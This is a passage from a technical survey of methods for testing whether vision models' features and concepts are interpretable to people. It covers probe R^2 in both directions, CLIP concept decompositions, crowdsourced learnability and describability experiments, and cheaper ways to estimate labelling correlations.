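A representation with two features shows how both numbers can arise. The first feature is ten times the brightness of the image, and the second is the position of a dog. Brightness and position are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1. A linear probe can predict position perfectly from the second feature, so the forward $R^2$ is 1. But position accounts for only 1 of the features' 101 units of variance, so the reverse $R^2$ is about 0.01. K-means would group these images by brightness unless one first rescaled the features as Laina and colleagues did.

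The score of 0.18 could not have reached 1. A linear map from 12 numbers can span at most 12 dimensions of the representation, so it can explain no more variance than the 12 directions in which the features vary most. For the underwater scenes, those directions held 61% of the variance. The reverse $R^2$ there was 0.21, or 35% of the maximum, compared with 5% for an untrained network. Some of the unexplained variance may come from properties that the researchers varied but left out of this test, such as skin colour and the direction people faced.

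Kutluozen and colleagues also found that untrained networks can do well on forward probes. With a suitable probe setting, an untrained DINOv3 reached an $R^2$ of 0.66 on the positions, although it did poorly on the small animals. Its reverse $R^2$ was only 0.02. In a simulation with two hidden variables, forward prediction was almost perfect for random networks with about 100 or more features.

From the smallest DINOv3 model to the largest, the forward $R^2$ rose from 0.86 to 0.91, while the reverse $R^2$ fell from 0.26 to 0.17. Positions can be easier to decode from a larger network even when they account for a smaller share of its representation. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs with labelled attributes, DINOv3 and CLIP reached 28–36% of the maximum, compared with 7–11% for untrained networks.

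The pattern did not hold on two standard sets of simple objects, where the trained networks had better forward scores than untrained ones but lower reverse scores. Reverse $R^2$ also gives little weight to a concept that occupies a direction with low variance, even if the network relies heavily on that concept. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting reverse $R^2$ alongside probe accuracy and a test of whether a probe still works in a different visual style. DINOv3's probes partly worked in a different style, with a correlation between predicted and true positions of 0.65 across styles, compared with 0.91 within a style.

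Researchers who compare networks with brains also predict in both directions. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) predicts neurons from a network's units and units from neurons, then combines the two scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. For scores of 0.88 and 0.18, the harmonic mean would be 0.30.

### Rebuilding an embedding from named concepts

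CLIP allows a more direct comparison because it turns images and text into vectors, called embeddings, in the same space. The embedding of the word "dog" is a direction in that space. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) uses this shared space to write an image's embedding as a sum of a few named concepts, without labels or training.

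Their vocabulary has 10,000 words and 5,000 two-word phrases that are common in image captions from the web. Image and text embeddings occupy different regions of CLIP's space, so the researchers first subtract the average of each. They then look for weights $w$ that solve

$$\min_{w \ge 0} \; \lVert Cw - z \rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda \lVert w \rVert_1,$$

where $z$ is the image's embedding and the columns of $C$ are the concept embeddings. The first term makes the sum resemble the image. The second penalises the total weight, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. Negative weights are not allowed, because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning.

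If the concept vectors were all at right angles to each other, each weight would be the concept's overlap with the image minus $\lambda$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and overlaps of 0.7 for "dog", 0.5 for "grass" and 0.1 for "ball", the weights would be 0.5, 0.3 and 0. Real concept vectors overlap, so "dog" and "puppy" can account for the same part of the image, and a larger weight on one tends to lower the weight on the other. Bhalla and colleagues typically get 5 to 20 concepts per image.

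They tested how much of the information in CLIP's embeddings this translation preserves. For zero-shot classification, which picks the class name whose embedding is closest to the image's, the rebuilt embeddings were nearly as accurate as the originals. But their cosine similarity to the originals was often no higher than that of sums of random vectors. The researchers' explanation is that CLIP also encodes things that have no meaning for people, which named concepts cannot capture. The same result could also occur if CLIP encoded meaningful things that the vocabulary lacks, or if concepts didn't simply add up. The vocabulary did have gaps. Many ImageNet classes are species with longer names, such as "red-breasted merganser", and adding the class names improved accuracy.

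SpLiCE can still reveal what a dataset contains. In CIFAR100, a set of small labelled images, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman", while only ordinary clothing appeared for "man". The researchers checked by hand and found that at least 70 of the 600 images of women showed them in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed. They also tested whether a concept's weight carries the information its name suggests. Removing the concepts "glasses" and "eyewear" from the representations of face photographs lowered the accuracy of detecting glasses from 88% to 69%, while accuracy for gender fell only from 97% to 96%. This is evidence that the names of those two concepts are accurate, but not the names of the other 15,000. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) classes SpLiCE as a method for interpreting CLIP, not as a classifier,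 although Bhalla and colleagues trained linear probes on its weights.

Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, use a similar sum to build a classifier, which they call PCBM-ReD. Instead of starting from a fixed vocabulary, they look for concepts in CLIP's own features:

1. A sparse autoencoder splits CLIP's image embeddings into latents.
2. A multimodal language model describes the images that activate each latent most. A second language model turns the descriptions into candidate concepts and removes those that are not visible or not relevant to the task.
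3. An algorithm adds concepts one at a time, always choosing the one whose text embedding most improves the reconstruction of the images.
4. Each image becomes a weighted sum of a few of these concepts. The method discards whatever the sum leaves out and trains a linear classifier on the rest.

Across 11 datasets, this classifier averaged 86.97% accuracy, compared with 87.38% for a linear probe on the original embeddings. Accuracy levelled off at about 300 concepts.

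These numbers show that the sum keeps almost everything a linear classifier needs, but not that the names are right. A few hundred vectors pointing in different directions can rebuild much of an embedding whatever words they stand for, and the algorithm picks them to do so. In one of Gong and colleagues' examples, the method correctly identifies a Tibetan terrier, a shaggy dog, but lists "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes" as its main reason. In a user study, 39 volunteers rated the method's explanations as more visible in the image and more relevant to the prediction than those of two simpler versions. The volunteers saw the prediction next to the explanation, so their ratings measure how convincing the explanation seemed, not whether they could have used it to recognise new images.

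## Testing whether people can learn and describe what a feature groups together

Older studies of single features also relied on people's opinions, which can't be marked right or wrong. Laina and colleagues (2020) describe the usual protocol, in which researchers showed people the images that most activated a unit and asked them to name what the images had in common. Other researchers asked whether the images shared a concept at all, or which of several visualisations people preferred.

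The answers depend on each person's standards. Shown nine dogs of different breeds on lawns, one rater may write "dog", another may write "dog on grass", and a third may see no clear pattern because the breeds differ. Adding raters makes the average more stable but doesn't show which rater is right about the unit. Asking whether a given description fits the top images is no better, because it measures only recall.

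### How far people's groups and names overlap

Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much such answers vary between people. They used photographs of 12 bird species from the CUB dataset. For each species, they trained a small extra network that compresses 4,096 features of a classifier into five with almost no change in accuracy. For every photograph, they kept the features that together supplied at least 90% of the evidence for the species, and made a heat map of the image region behind each one. This gave about 1,500 heat maps. Five annotators sorted each species' maps into groups and named the groups. Annotators could set aside any map that made no sense.

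For most species, the annotators left roughly 20–40% of the maps unnamed, and they tended to leave out the same ones. Most often all five named a map, and the next most common outcome was that none did.

To compare two people's groups, the researchers matched each of one person's groups with at most one of the other's, choosing the pairs that had the most maps in common. Suppose one person sorts 100 maps into "head" (50) and "wing" (50), while another makes the same "wing" group but splits the head maps into "eye" (30) and "beak" (20). The best pairing matches "head" with "eye" and "wing" with "wing", for an agreement of 80%. If "head" can match both smaller groups, agreement is 100%. Agreement averaged 78% with the first method and 91% with the second. Some of this agreement is automatic, since two people who each make only two groups will agree on at least half the maps under the best pairing,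 even if they sort at random.

People agreed less on the names. Among maps in paired groups, the two names meant the same thing only 57% of the time, even though the researchers counted "beak" and "nose" as equivalent. Also accepting names that overlapped, such as "wing" and "wing and eye", raised this to 98%. Five people can therefore see much the same groups but list quite different concepts.

People can also agree on a wrong name. Everyone might call a group "eye" when the feature responds to the dark feathers around the eye, and the procedure would not reveal the mistake.

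### Learning a group from ten examples

Laina and colleagues replaced the naming question with a task that has a right answer. A rater sees ten images from a group and two new images, one from the group and one from outside it, and chooses the one that fits the examples better. Learnability, which they also call semantic coherence, is the probability of choosing correctly:

$$C(\mathcal{X}_c) = P\big(h(\hat{\mathcal{X}}_c, x_z, x_{1-z}) = z\big).$$

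Here $\mathcal{X}_c$ is the group, $\hat{\mathcal{X}}_c$ the ten examples, $x_0$ the new member and $x_1$ the outsider. A coin flip $z$ decides which of the two comes first, and $h$ is the rater's guess of $z$.

For describability, a short description $D_c$ takes the place of the examples:

$$C(\mathcal{X}_c, D_c) = P\big(h(D_c, x_z, x_{1-z}) = z\big).$$

Guessing gives 50% accuracy in both versions. If a rater recognises the answer in a share $k$ of the tasks and guesses in the rest, accuracy is $(1+k)/2$, so a score of 75% means the rater recognised the answer in only half the tasks.

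The researchers tested clusters from two self-supervised methods, both using a ResNet-50 and ImageNet's training images. SeLa learns to assign images to 3,000 clusters during training. MoCo doesn't produce clusters, so they applied k-means with 3,000 centres to its representations. They also tested 20 ImageNet classes as a check on the method.

Each group got 20 tasks in each version of the test, for a total of 12,000 tasks across all versions. Three raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk answered each task. In the describability version, a rater could do only one task per group per day. Without this limit, a rater who saw several pairs with the same description could learn from the pictures what the group looked like, and the score would no longer measure the description alone.

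### Agreement beyond chance

Three answers per task also show how consistent the raters were. Laina and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the share of answer pairs within a task that differ, and $D_e$ is the share that would differ if one paired answers at random across all tasks. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Because a coin flip decides the order of the images, $D_e$ is about 0.5 here.

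At the same accuracy, a higher alpha means that the difficulty lies in particular tasks, not in lapses by individual raters. For example, accuracy is 90% if all raters recognise the answer in the same 80% of tasks and guess in the other 20%. Two raters then disagree only on the guessed tasks, half the time, so $D_o$ is 0.1 and alpha is 0.8. If instead every rater has a 90% chance of being right on every task, accuracy is still 90%, but two raters differ with probability $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$, and alpha is only 0.64.

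### Groups that ImageNet has no name for

To see whether people recognise only the groups that match ImageNet's classes, the researchers sorted the clusters by purity:

$$\Pi(\mathcal{X}_c) = 1 - \frac{H(l(\mathcal{X}_c))}{\log K}.$$

$H$ is the entropy of the ImageNet labels within the cluster and $K$ is the number of labels, 1,000. If all images have the same label, purity is 1. If $n$ labels are equally common, purity is $1 - \log n / \log 1000$, which gives 0.90 for two labels, 0.67 for ten and 0.50 for about 32. A cluster with a purity of 0.5 is therefore far more mixed than readers might expect. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues use "purity" differently, for the share of a group's images that belong to its most common category.

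The table shows learnability for ten clusters per purity band and method. The second column gives the number of equally common labels that would produce the same purity. "Random" and "hard" refer to how the researchers chose the outsider.

| Purity | Equally common labels | SeLa, random | SeLa, hard | MoCo, random | MoCo, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 63–126 | 71.8% | 55.3% | 89.8% | 56.8% |
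| 0.4–0.5 | 32–63 | 94.2% | 60.0% | 93.8% | 63.2% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 16–32 | 97.2% | 71.8% | 96.5% | 62.5% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 8–16 | 99.7% | 63.2% | 98.8% | 64.7% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4–8 | 98.0% | 65.3% | 100.0% | 63.5% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 2–4 | 99.8% | 63.8% | 99.5% | 64.3% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 1–2 | 98.8% | 72.2% | 99.2% | 74.8% |

When the outsider was chosen at random, raters were 99.0% accurate on the ImageNet classes, so they understood the task. On SeLa's clusters, accuracy rose from 71.8% in the lowest purity band to 94.2% in the next, and for both methods it stayed above 96% from a purity of 0.5 upwards. Clusters in the 0.5–0.6 band are as mixed as if they contained 16 to 32 equally common labels, yet people recognised new members almost as reliably as they did for ImageNet classes.

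One SeLa cluster of intermediate purity, which contains pictures of babies, shows how this can happen. ImageNet has no label for babies, and the most frequent label in the cluster is "bassinet". People learned the group easily, but it looked mixed when compared with ImageNet's labels. The SeLa and MoCo clusters also matched each other more closely than either matched ImageNet's labels. Normalised mutual information, adjusted for chance, was 44.0 between SeLa and MoCo, 40.7 between SeLa and ImageNet, and 37.3 between MoCo and ImageNet. Two quite different training methods had thus found some of the same groups that ImageNet has no labels for.

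The lowest band is less clear. Many of its clusters consist of blurry or grainy photographs with little else in common. If raters either all recognised the answer or all guessed, MoCo's 89.8% accuracy in this band would give an alpha of 0.80, which matches the observed value. SeLa's 71.8% accuracy would give 0.44, but its observed alpha was 0.33, so individual raters also differed in what they noticed.

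The confidence intervals around these scores are narrow, about ±4 percentage points for the lowest SeLa band. But they are calculated as if the 600 answers in a band were independent, and those answers come from only ten clusters. A different ten clusters could give a score outside the interval, especially at low purity.

### Outsiders from the nearest cluster

A random image from ImageNet usually looks nothing like the ten examples. If the examples all show dogs on grass and the two choices are another dog and a teapot, a rater who has noticed only that the examples show animals will choose correctly. High learnability with random outsiders therefore shows that a group has some recognisable property, but not that the rater knows exactly which images belong to it.

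Laina and colleagues made the task harder by taking the outsider from the most similar cluster,

$$c^* = \arg\min_{c' \neq c} \lVert \alpha(\mathcal{X}_c) - \alpha(\mathcal{X}_{c'}) \rVert,$$

where $\alpha(\mathcal{X})$, unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha, is the average representation of a cluster's images. Scores dropped to between 55% and 75%. By the formula above, raters recognised the right answer in about 11% to 50% of the tasks and guessed in the others.

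Low scores against hard outsiders, which come from the nearest cluster, do not mean that most clusters are incoherent. With 3,000 clusters for images from 1,000 classes, the nearest cluster often shows the same thing. If k-means split a coherent group of snow leopards into two random halves, each half would still score close to 100% against random outsiders but only 50% against the other half. Laina and colleagues found such cases among clusters of high purity and advise against judging coherence by hard outsiders alone.

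Some splits follow a visible difference. For example, SeLa separated portraits of snow leopards from pictures of the whole animal, and beach volleyball from indoor volleyball, although ImageNet has one label for each pair. The hard test measures whether people can see distinctions like these, so its results depend on both the representation and the number of clusters.

### When a sentence works better than examples

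For the describability test, people wrote a short description of each cluster. For the 20 ImageNet classes, the class name served as the description. Laina and colleagues also tested computer-generated captions. The table shows how often raters chose the right image from the description alone.

| Purity | SeLa, human | SeLa, automatic | MoCo, human | MoCo, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 84.2% | 78.7% | 78.3% | 83.7% |
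| 0.4–0.5 | 95.3% | 93.3% | 95.0% | 90.7% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 94.3% | 94.5% | 96.5% | 92.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 97.0% | 96.0% | 96.3% | 96.8% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 95.8% | 94.8% | 98.0% | 97.3% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 99.0% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 98.7% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8% | 97.3% | 98.5% | 97.3% |

Describability is usually a little lower than learnability, as one would expect, because raters get a few words instead of ten pictures. Even the ImageNet classes dropped from 99.0% to 95.6%. Their 20 names included "admiral" and "monarch", two butterflies that raters may not have recognized by name alone.

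In SeLa's lowest band, however, descriptions worked better than examples (84.2% against 71.8%). A rater shown ten blurry photographs of ten different things may look for a common object when there is none, while the description "low quality photo" directs attention to the right property. A low learnability score can therefore mean that people overlooked a pattern they could easily have used. In MoCo's lowest band, examples worked better than descriptions (89.8% against 78.3%). Laina and colleagues note that a description of a less coherent group may fit only some of its members.

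### Captions from a program

The automatic captions came from a model trained to describe single images. It captioned every image in a cluster, and the program then chose the caption $s$ with the lowest value of

$$\bar{d}_{\text{in}}(s) - \bar{d}_{\text{out}}(s),$$

where $\bar{d}_{\text{in}}$ is its average distance from the cluster's other captions and $\bar{d}_{\text{out}}$ its average distance from the captions of all other clusters. A second network turns each caption into a vector so that captions with similar meanings are close together. If "a dog" has distances of 0.2 and 0.5, its value is −0.3. If "a dog in the snow" has distances of 0.3 and 0.8, its value is −0.5, and the program prefers it because it distinguishes the cluster better.

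Averaged over the seven bands, the automatic captions scored 93.3% for SeLa and 93.9% for MoCo, compared with 94.9% and 94.3% for the human descriptions. The gap is small partly because the task is easy. The program produced only 2,136 different captions for the 3,000 SeLa clusters, and 27 clusters shared the caption "biological species perched on a branch". That caption is enough to pick a bird over a random image, but it does not distinguish the 27 clusters from one another. The program also tended to name objects when a group shared a material or shape, describing a cluster of felt objects as a tennis ball.

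For a stricter comparison, the researchers searched Google Images with each description, took ten results, and checked which of SeLa's 3,000 clusters each image fell into. The right cluster came up for 18% of the images found with human descriptions and 13% of those found with automatic captions. The human descriptions were more specific, a difference that the choice between two images had not shown.

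### Natural examples and synthetic images

Another group of researchers used a similar choice task on single units to test feature visualisation, a popular way of showing what a unit responds to. A program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to produce a synthetic image that activates the unit very strongly. This image should contain only what activates the unit, whereas natural images can be ambiguous. For example, the top natural images for a unit that responds to feathers will also be full of beaks, branches and sky.

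Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people could learn what activates a unit in GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from the mid-2010s, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw nine reference images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it very weakly, along with two new photographs, one from each extreme. They had to pick the new photograph that activated the unit strongly.

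In the first experiment, ten people familiar with such networks judged 45 units. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% with natural ones. Without reference images, they were close to chance. With natural images, they were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

A second experiment with 23 participants and 80 other units varied the presentation. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 73% for natural and 64% for synthetic images. With nine images from each extreme, accuracy rose to 91% and 72%, respectively. The 13 participants without expertise did about as well as the ten experts, and units that researchers had hand-picked as easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones.

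Borowski and colleagues argue that natural images are the right test because people want to understand how units behave on them, though this could give natural reference images an unfair advantage. They also chose the most extreme images available to make the task as easy as possible, so the 92% is an upper limit on what people can predict. They say they were often surprised that participants had found the right answer.

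Synthetic images might still be better at isolating the cause of an activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch over a different region. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to dogs' eyes should reject the copy with the eyes covered.

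The researchers tested five conditions, with 50 crowd workers in each. Accuracy was about 67% with synthetic reference images and 60% with no reference images. Natural images, a mixture of natural and synthetic ones, and natural images with everything except the key region blurred all gave 66–67%. So the synthetic images helped a little, but no more than the alternatives did. Participants reached 60% without knowing anything about the unit, which suggests that they could sometimes guess the answer from the two copies alone, for instance when one patch covers the main object and the other covers only sky. The researchers also repeated the original comparison with crowd workers and again found natural images more helpful.

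### Larger networks and more training data

Larger networks might be easier to understand because having more units reduces the need for one unit to represent several things. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, gave crowd workers the original task for nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet images and others on 400 million captioned images from the web. For each network, they drew 84 units at random from different layers, and 30 people judged each unit. Of more than 130,000 answers, 76,000 passed the quality checks.

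With natural reference images, participants were right about 80% of the time for every network. Most differences between networks were not significant, and neither size nor training data improved the results. Participants scored lower on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, than on GoogLeNet. Synthetic images helped less than natural ones for every network the researchers tested them on, though they helped more for a ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial changes to its input than for an ordinary ResNet-50.

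The researchers chose enough units to detect a difference of ten percentage points, the smallest they considered important in practice. The study is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from scale, but it could have missed a benefit of two or three points.

People also understood the units less well than the 80% figure suggests. For two of the networks, the researchers replaced the most extreme test images with images from the 99th percentile of activations. These still activate the unit more than 99% of all images do, yet accuracy fell sharply with natural reference images and almost to chance with synthetic ones. Units that were easy in the original task were not reliably easy in this one. Participants had learned from the top images what activates a unit most strongly, but little about what activates it less strongly.

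### Finding the answer by elimination

Participants can also use the nine weakly activating images alone to choose correctly. If all nine show corn and one of the two test images does too, a participant can reject that image without knowing what the unit responds to. To check how often this works, Colin and colleagues replaced the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000, which should reveal almost nothing about the unit. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, but participants reached 60.0% for a ResNet-50 (2,480 trials) and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials).

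In the 2023 comparison, the ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, which leaves the ResNet-50 with 23 points and the transformer with about 27, and conclude that the ranking reverses. The reversal depends on correcting for the baselines by subtraction. Participants might instead solve a trial either by elimination or by understanding the unit, with the two methods succeeding independently, and guess when both fail. In that case, the ResNet-50's baseline of 60% means that elimination works in 20% of trials, and participants must understand the unit in 57.5% of trials to score 83% overall. The same calculation gives 56.9% for the transformer, which is nearly the same. Under either correction, the original three-point lead is not evidence that people understand the ResNet-50's units better.

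Laina and colleagues' task is less prone to this problem because it shows raters no examples from outside the group. Raters can still choose one image by ruling out the other, but only by comparing that other image with the group.

### Results for newer networks

People can judge only a small fraction of a network's units. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore replaces the human participants with DreamSim, a model trained on human similarity judgments to measure how similar two images look. DreamSim compares both test images with the two sets of reference images, and a formula turns the similarities into a probability of choosing correctly. A unit's score is the average probability over 20 tasks.

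For the units that people had judged in 2023, the scores correlated with human accuracy at 0.80. The researchers estimate that even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82, because 30 answers per unit leave some noise. They then tested 236 new participants on the units from two networks that were predicted to be easiest and hardest. The correlation between predictions and accuracy was 0.85.

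Across 835 networks, average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.54). Similarly, when the researchers trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs, its score jumped to about 0.93 after the first epoch and then declined as accuracy kept rising. They suspect the network learns detectors for colours and simple shapes first and later replaces them with more complex ones.

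If they are right, the task itself causes part of the decline. Images that activate a unit responding to blue are very easy to match by eye, while the top images for a unit responding to kitchen tools look quite different from one another. Even before training, when the units depended mostly on colour, the score was above chance. A higher score means that people can match the images more easily, though the concept behind them may be trivial.

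Colin and colleagues dropped the choice between two images altogether. In their study of six vision transformers, which used latents from sparse autoencoders, participants saw nine top images with heat maps and a synthetic image. They then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. The score depends on $p$, the share of pixels with a lower activation than the clicked one, and on $p_\mu$, the same share for the image's average activation:

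$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5 \cdot \dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu, \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5 \cdot \dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the average lies at the 70th percentile and someone clicks on a pixel at the 94th, the score is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.24/0.30 = 0.9$. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicks would average $0.75 - p_\mu/2$, or 0.4 in this example. Chance is therefore lower for features with small, sharp peaks than for features with spread-out activity.

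On a scale of 0 to 100, the supervised ViT-B scored 86, followed by CLIP and DINOv3 at about 80 and SigLIP and DINOv2 at about 71. A smaller supervised transformer also scored 80. People's descriptions of the same feature were most alike for the supervised ViT-B, with an average similarity of 0.52 between their sentence embeddings, compared with 0.43 to 0.46 for the four newer models. The comparison may favour supervised networks, because the researchers selected the features that mattered most for predicting ImageNet's classes, which those networks had been trained on. But the result is consistent with the earlier studies, which found that newer and more capable networks don't necessarily have features that people find easier to understand. DINOv3's clear lead over DINOv2 in the clicking task suggests that training can make features easier to understand, since DINOv3's training explicitly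 encourages features to respond to specific places in an image.

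## What a crowdsourced test costs and how the cost is cut

Most crowdsourced tests of a unit's description measure only recall, because calculating an exact correlation requires people to label every image in the probing dataset. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of this labeling and developed two much cheaper ways to estimate the correlation.

### The price of a full set of labels

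The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each task, a worker read a description of a concept and selected which of 15 images showed it. According to *Beyond Top Activations*, a task took about 15 seconds and paid 5 cents, or roughly $12 an hour, and Amazon's fee added 1 cent. Each image rating therefore cost $0.06 / 15 = $0.004.

The probing dataset was ImageNet's validation set, which has 50,000 images. With three raters per image, the full set of labels costs

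$$50{,}000 \times 3 \times \$0.004 = \$600.$$

That pays for testing one description of one unit. The last block of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 units, so testing one description of each would cost about $1.2 million. By contrast, three raters can judge a unit's 15 top images for 18 cents.

### Rare concepts and rater errors

Even labels that cost $600 are inaccurate. The researchers compared workers' answers with ImageNet's labels and estimated that workers were wrong about 23% of the time. The table uses the earlier example of a perfect unit, which is active on exactly the 50 images of one ImageNet class and so has a correlation of 1 with correct labels. It shows what to expect if a majority vote decides each label and every rater independently has a 23% chance of being wrong on each image.

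| Raters per image | Correct positives | False positives | Correlation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.5 | 11,489 | 0.04 | $200 |
| 3 | 43.3 | 6,712 | 0.07 | $600 |
| 9 | 48.3 | 1,747 | 0.16 | $1,800 |

False positives outnumber true positives because 999 images lack the concept for every one that has it. If half of the images had the concept, a single rater with the same error rate would give a correlation of 0.54.

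The study's 2025 preprint had put the error rate at 13%. At that rate, a single pass would produce about 6,500 false positives and 44 true positives. Both calculations probably overstate the problem, since someone who mistakes a coyote for a wolf is unlikely to mistake a teapot for one. But even a 1% error rate would reduce the correlation to 0.30.

### Choosing which images to show

A smaller sample of images is cheaper, but a random sample usually misses a rare concept altogether. To see how much this matters, we can write the correlation as an average over the $N$ images,

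$$\rho = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar{a}_{ki}\, \bar{c}_{ti},$$

where the bars mean that the activations and the concept labels have each been rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For the perfect unit above, the product is 999 on each of the 50 images with the concept and 0.001 on each of the others. The 50 images therefore supply 99.9% of the correlation.

A random sample of 180 images has an 84% chance of containing none of them, in which case the average product is close to 0. If the sample contains exactly one, the average is about 5.6, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1. The estimates would average 1 over many samples, but a single estimate is useless.

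Importance sampling draws the informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. Let $p(x) = 1/N$ be an image's chance of selection in a random draw and $q(x)$ its chance under the new scheme. Each product gets multiplied by $p(x)/q(x)$, so an image that is ten times as likely to appear counts a tenth as much. The expected result stays the same, because

$$\sum_x q(x)\, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, \bar{a}_k(x)\, \bar{c}_t(x) = \sum_x p(x)\, \bar{a}_k(x)\, \bar{c}_t(x).$$

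The estimate varies least when $q(x)$ is proportional to $|\bar{a}_k(x)\,\bar{c}_t(x)|$. In the example, this scheme picks one of the 50 images 99.9% of the time and gives each a weight of 1/999. Every draw contributes exactly 1, so a single image would be enough. Real units have both positive and negative products, so some variation remains.

The best scheme depends on the concept labels, which are what the study is trying to collect. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore let SigLIP, an image-text model, estimate the labels in advance, and draw images from the mixture

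$$q(x) = 0.8\, q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x) + 0.2\, p(x).$$

Because of the random part, every image keeps at least a fifth of its original chance of being sampled, so no weight can exceed 5. Without it, an image that SigLIP wrongly scored as irrelevant would rarely be sampled, and would have a very large weight when it was. If SigLIP's estimates are poor, the result is noisier, but the weights keep it from being systematically too high or too low.

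How much this helps depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. *Beyond Top Activations* compares the two kinds of sample on 2,048 units, with 180 images each. The error is the absolute difference between the estimated and true correlations, divided by the true correlation.

| SigLIP's AUC for the concept | Units | Error, random images | Error, SigLIP-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 217 | 27% | 27% |
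| 0.6–0.8 | 209 | 41% | 35% |
| 0.8–0.95 | 204 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.95–0.99 | 359 | 51% | 21% |
| Above 0.99 | 1,059 | 68% | 9% |

Guidance cuts the error more than sevenfold for the half of the units whose concepts SigLIP recognises almost perfectly. It makes almost no difference for concepts on which SigLIP performs close to chance, which are also the concepts for which human labels are hardest to replace.

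### Weighing the votes

A majority vote treats two "yes" answers as proof, however unlikely the concept was to begin with. Bayes' rule takes the starting probability, called the prior, into account. If each rater is wrong with probability $\eta$, the votes change the odds as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{present} \mid \text{votes})}{P(\text{absent} \mid \text{votes})} = \frac{P(\text{present})}{P(\text{absent})} \times \left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\right)^{\text{yes} - \text{no}}.$$

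With $\eta = 0.23$, each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.77/0.23, or 3.35, and each "no" divides them by the same number. If the prior is 1%, two "yes" votes multiply the odds by 11.2, from 1:99 to 11.2:99, which is a probability of 10%.

| Votes | Prior 1% | Prior 5% | Prior 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 yes | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| 2 yes | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| 3 no | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.03 |

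The result is sensitive to the error rate. With the preprint's 13% error rate, two "yes" votes would raise a 1% prior to 31% and a 50% prior to 98%.

These probabilities replace the ones and zeros in the concept vector. Oikarinen and colleagues used two kinds of prior. The uniform prior is 5% for every image, and any value between 2% and 20% worked about as well, probably because changing it mostly rescales the concept vector, which does not affect a correlation. The SigLIP prior is the SigLIP model's estimate for each image, so the test combines human and machine judgment. The same two "yes" votes can give a probability of 0.10 or 0.92, depending on that estimate.

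### The published savings

Oikarinen and colleagues report that guided sampling reduces the number of images needed by a factor of about 13 and that Bayesian aggregation reduces the ratings needed per image by a factor of about 3. Together, they make the test about 40 times cheaper. According to the project page for *Beyond Top Activations*, testing 1,000 unit-description pairs costs $2,160 instead of roughly $90,000.

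The larger sum is the estimated price of reaching the same accuracy with random images and majority votes, not of labelling everything, which would cost $600,000. Most of the saving comes from the sampling. In a simulation with a 23% error rate, random images with majority votes needed 40 times as many ratings as the combined method, and random images with Bayesian aggregation needed 25 times as many.

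Earlier versions reported larger savings. The preprint combined factors of 30 and 5 for a 150-fold reduction, from $108,000 to $720. A workshop poster by Oikarinen and colleagues reported a reduction of about 60-fold, from $45,000 to $800. These factors are rough because they depend on the raters' error rate and the target accuracy. The actual spending is easier to check. In the final version, each pair took 180 images with three raters each, for a total of 540 ratings at a cost of $2.16.

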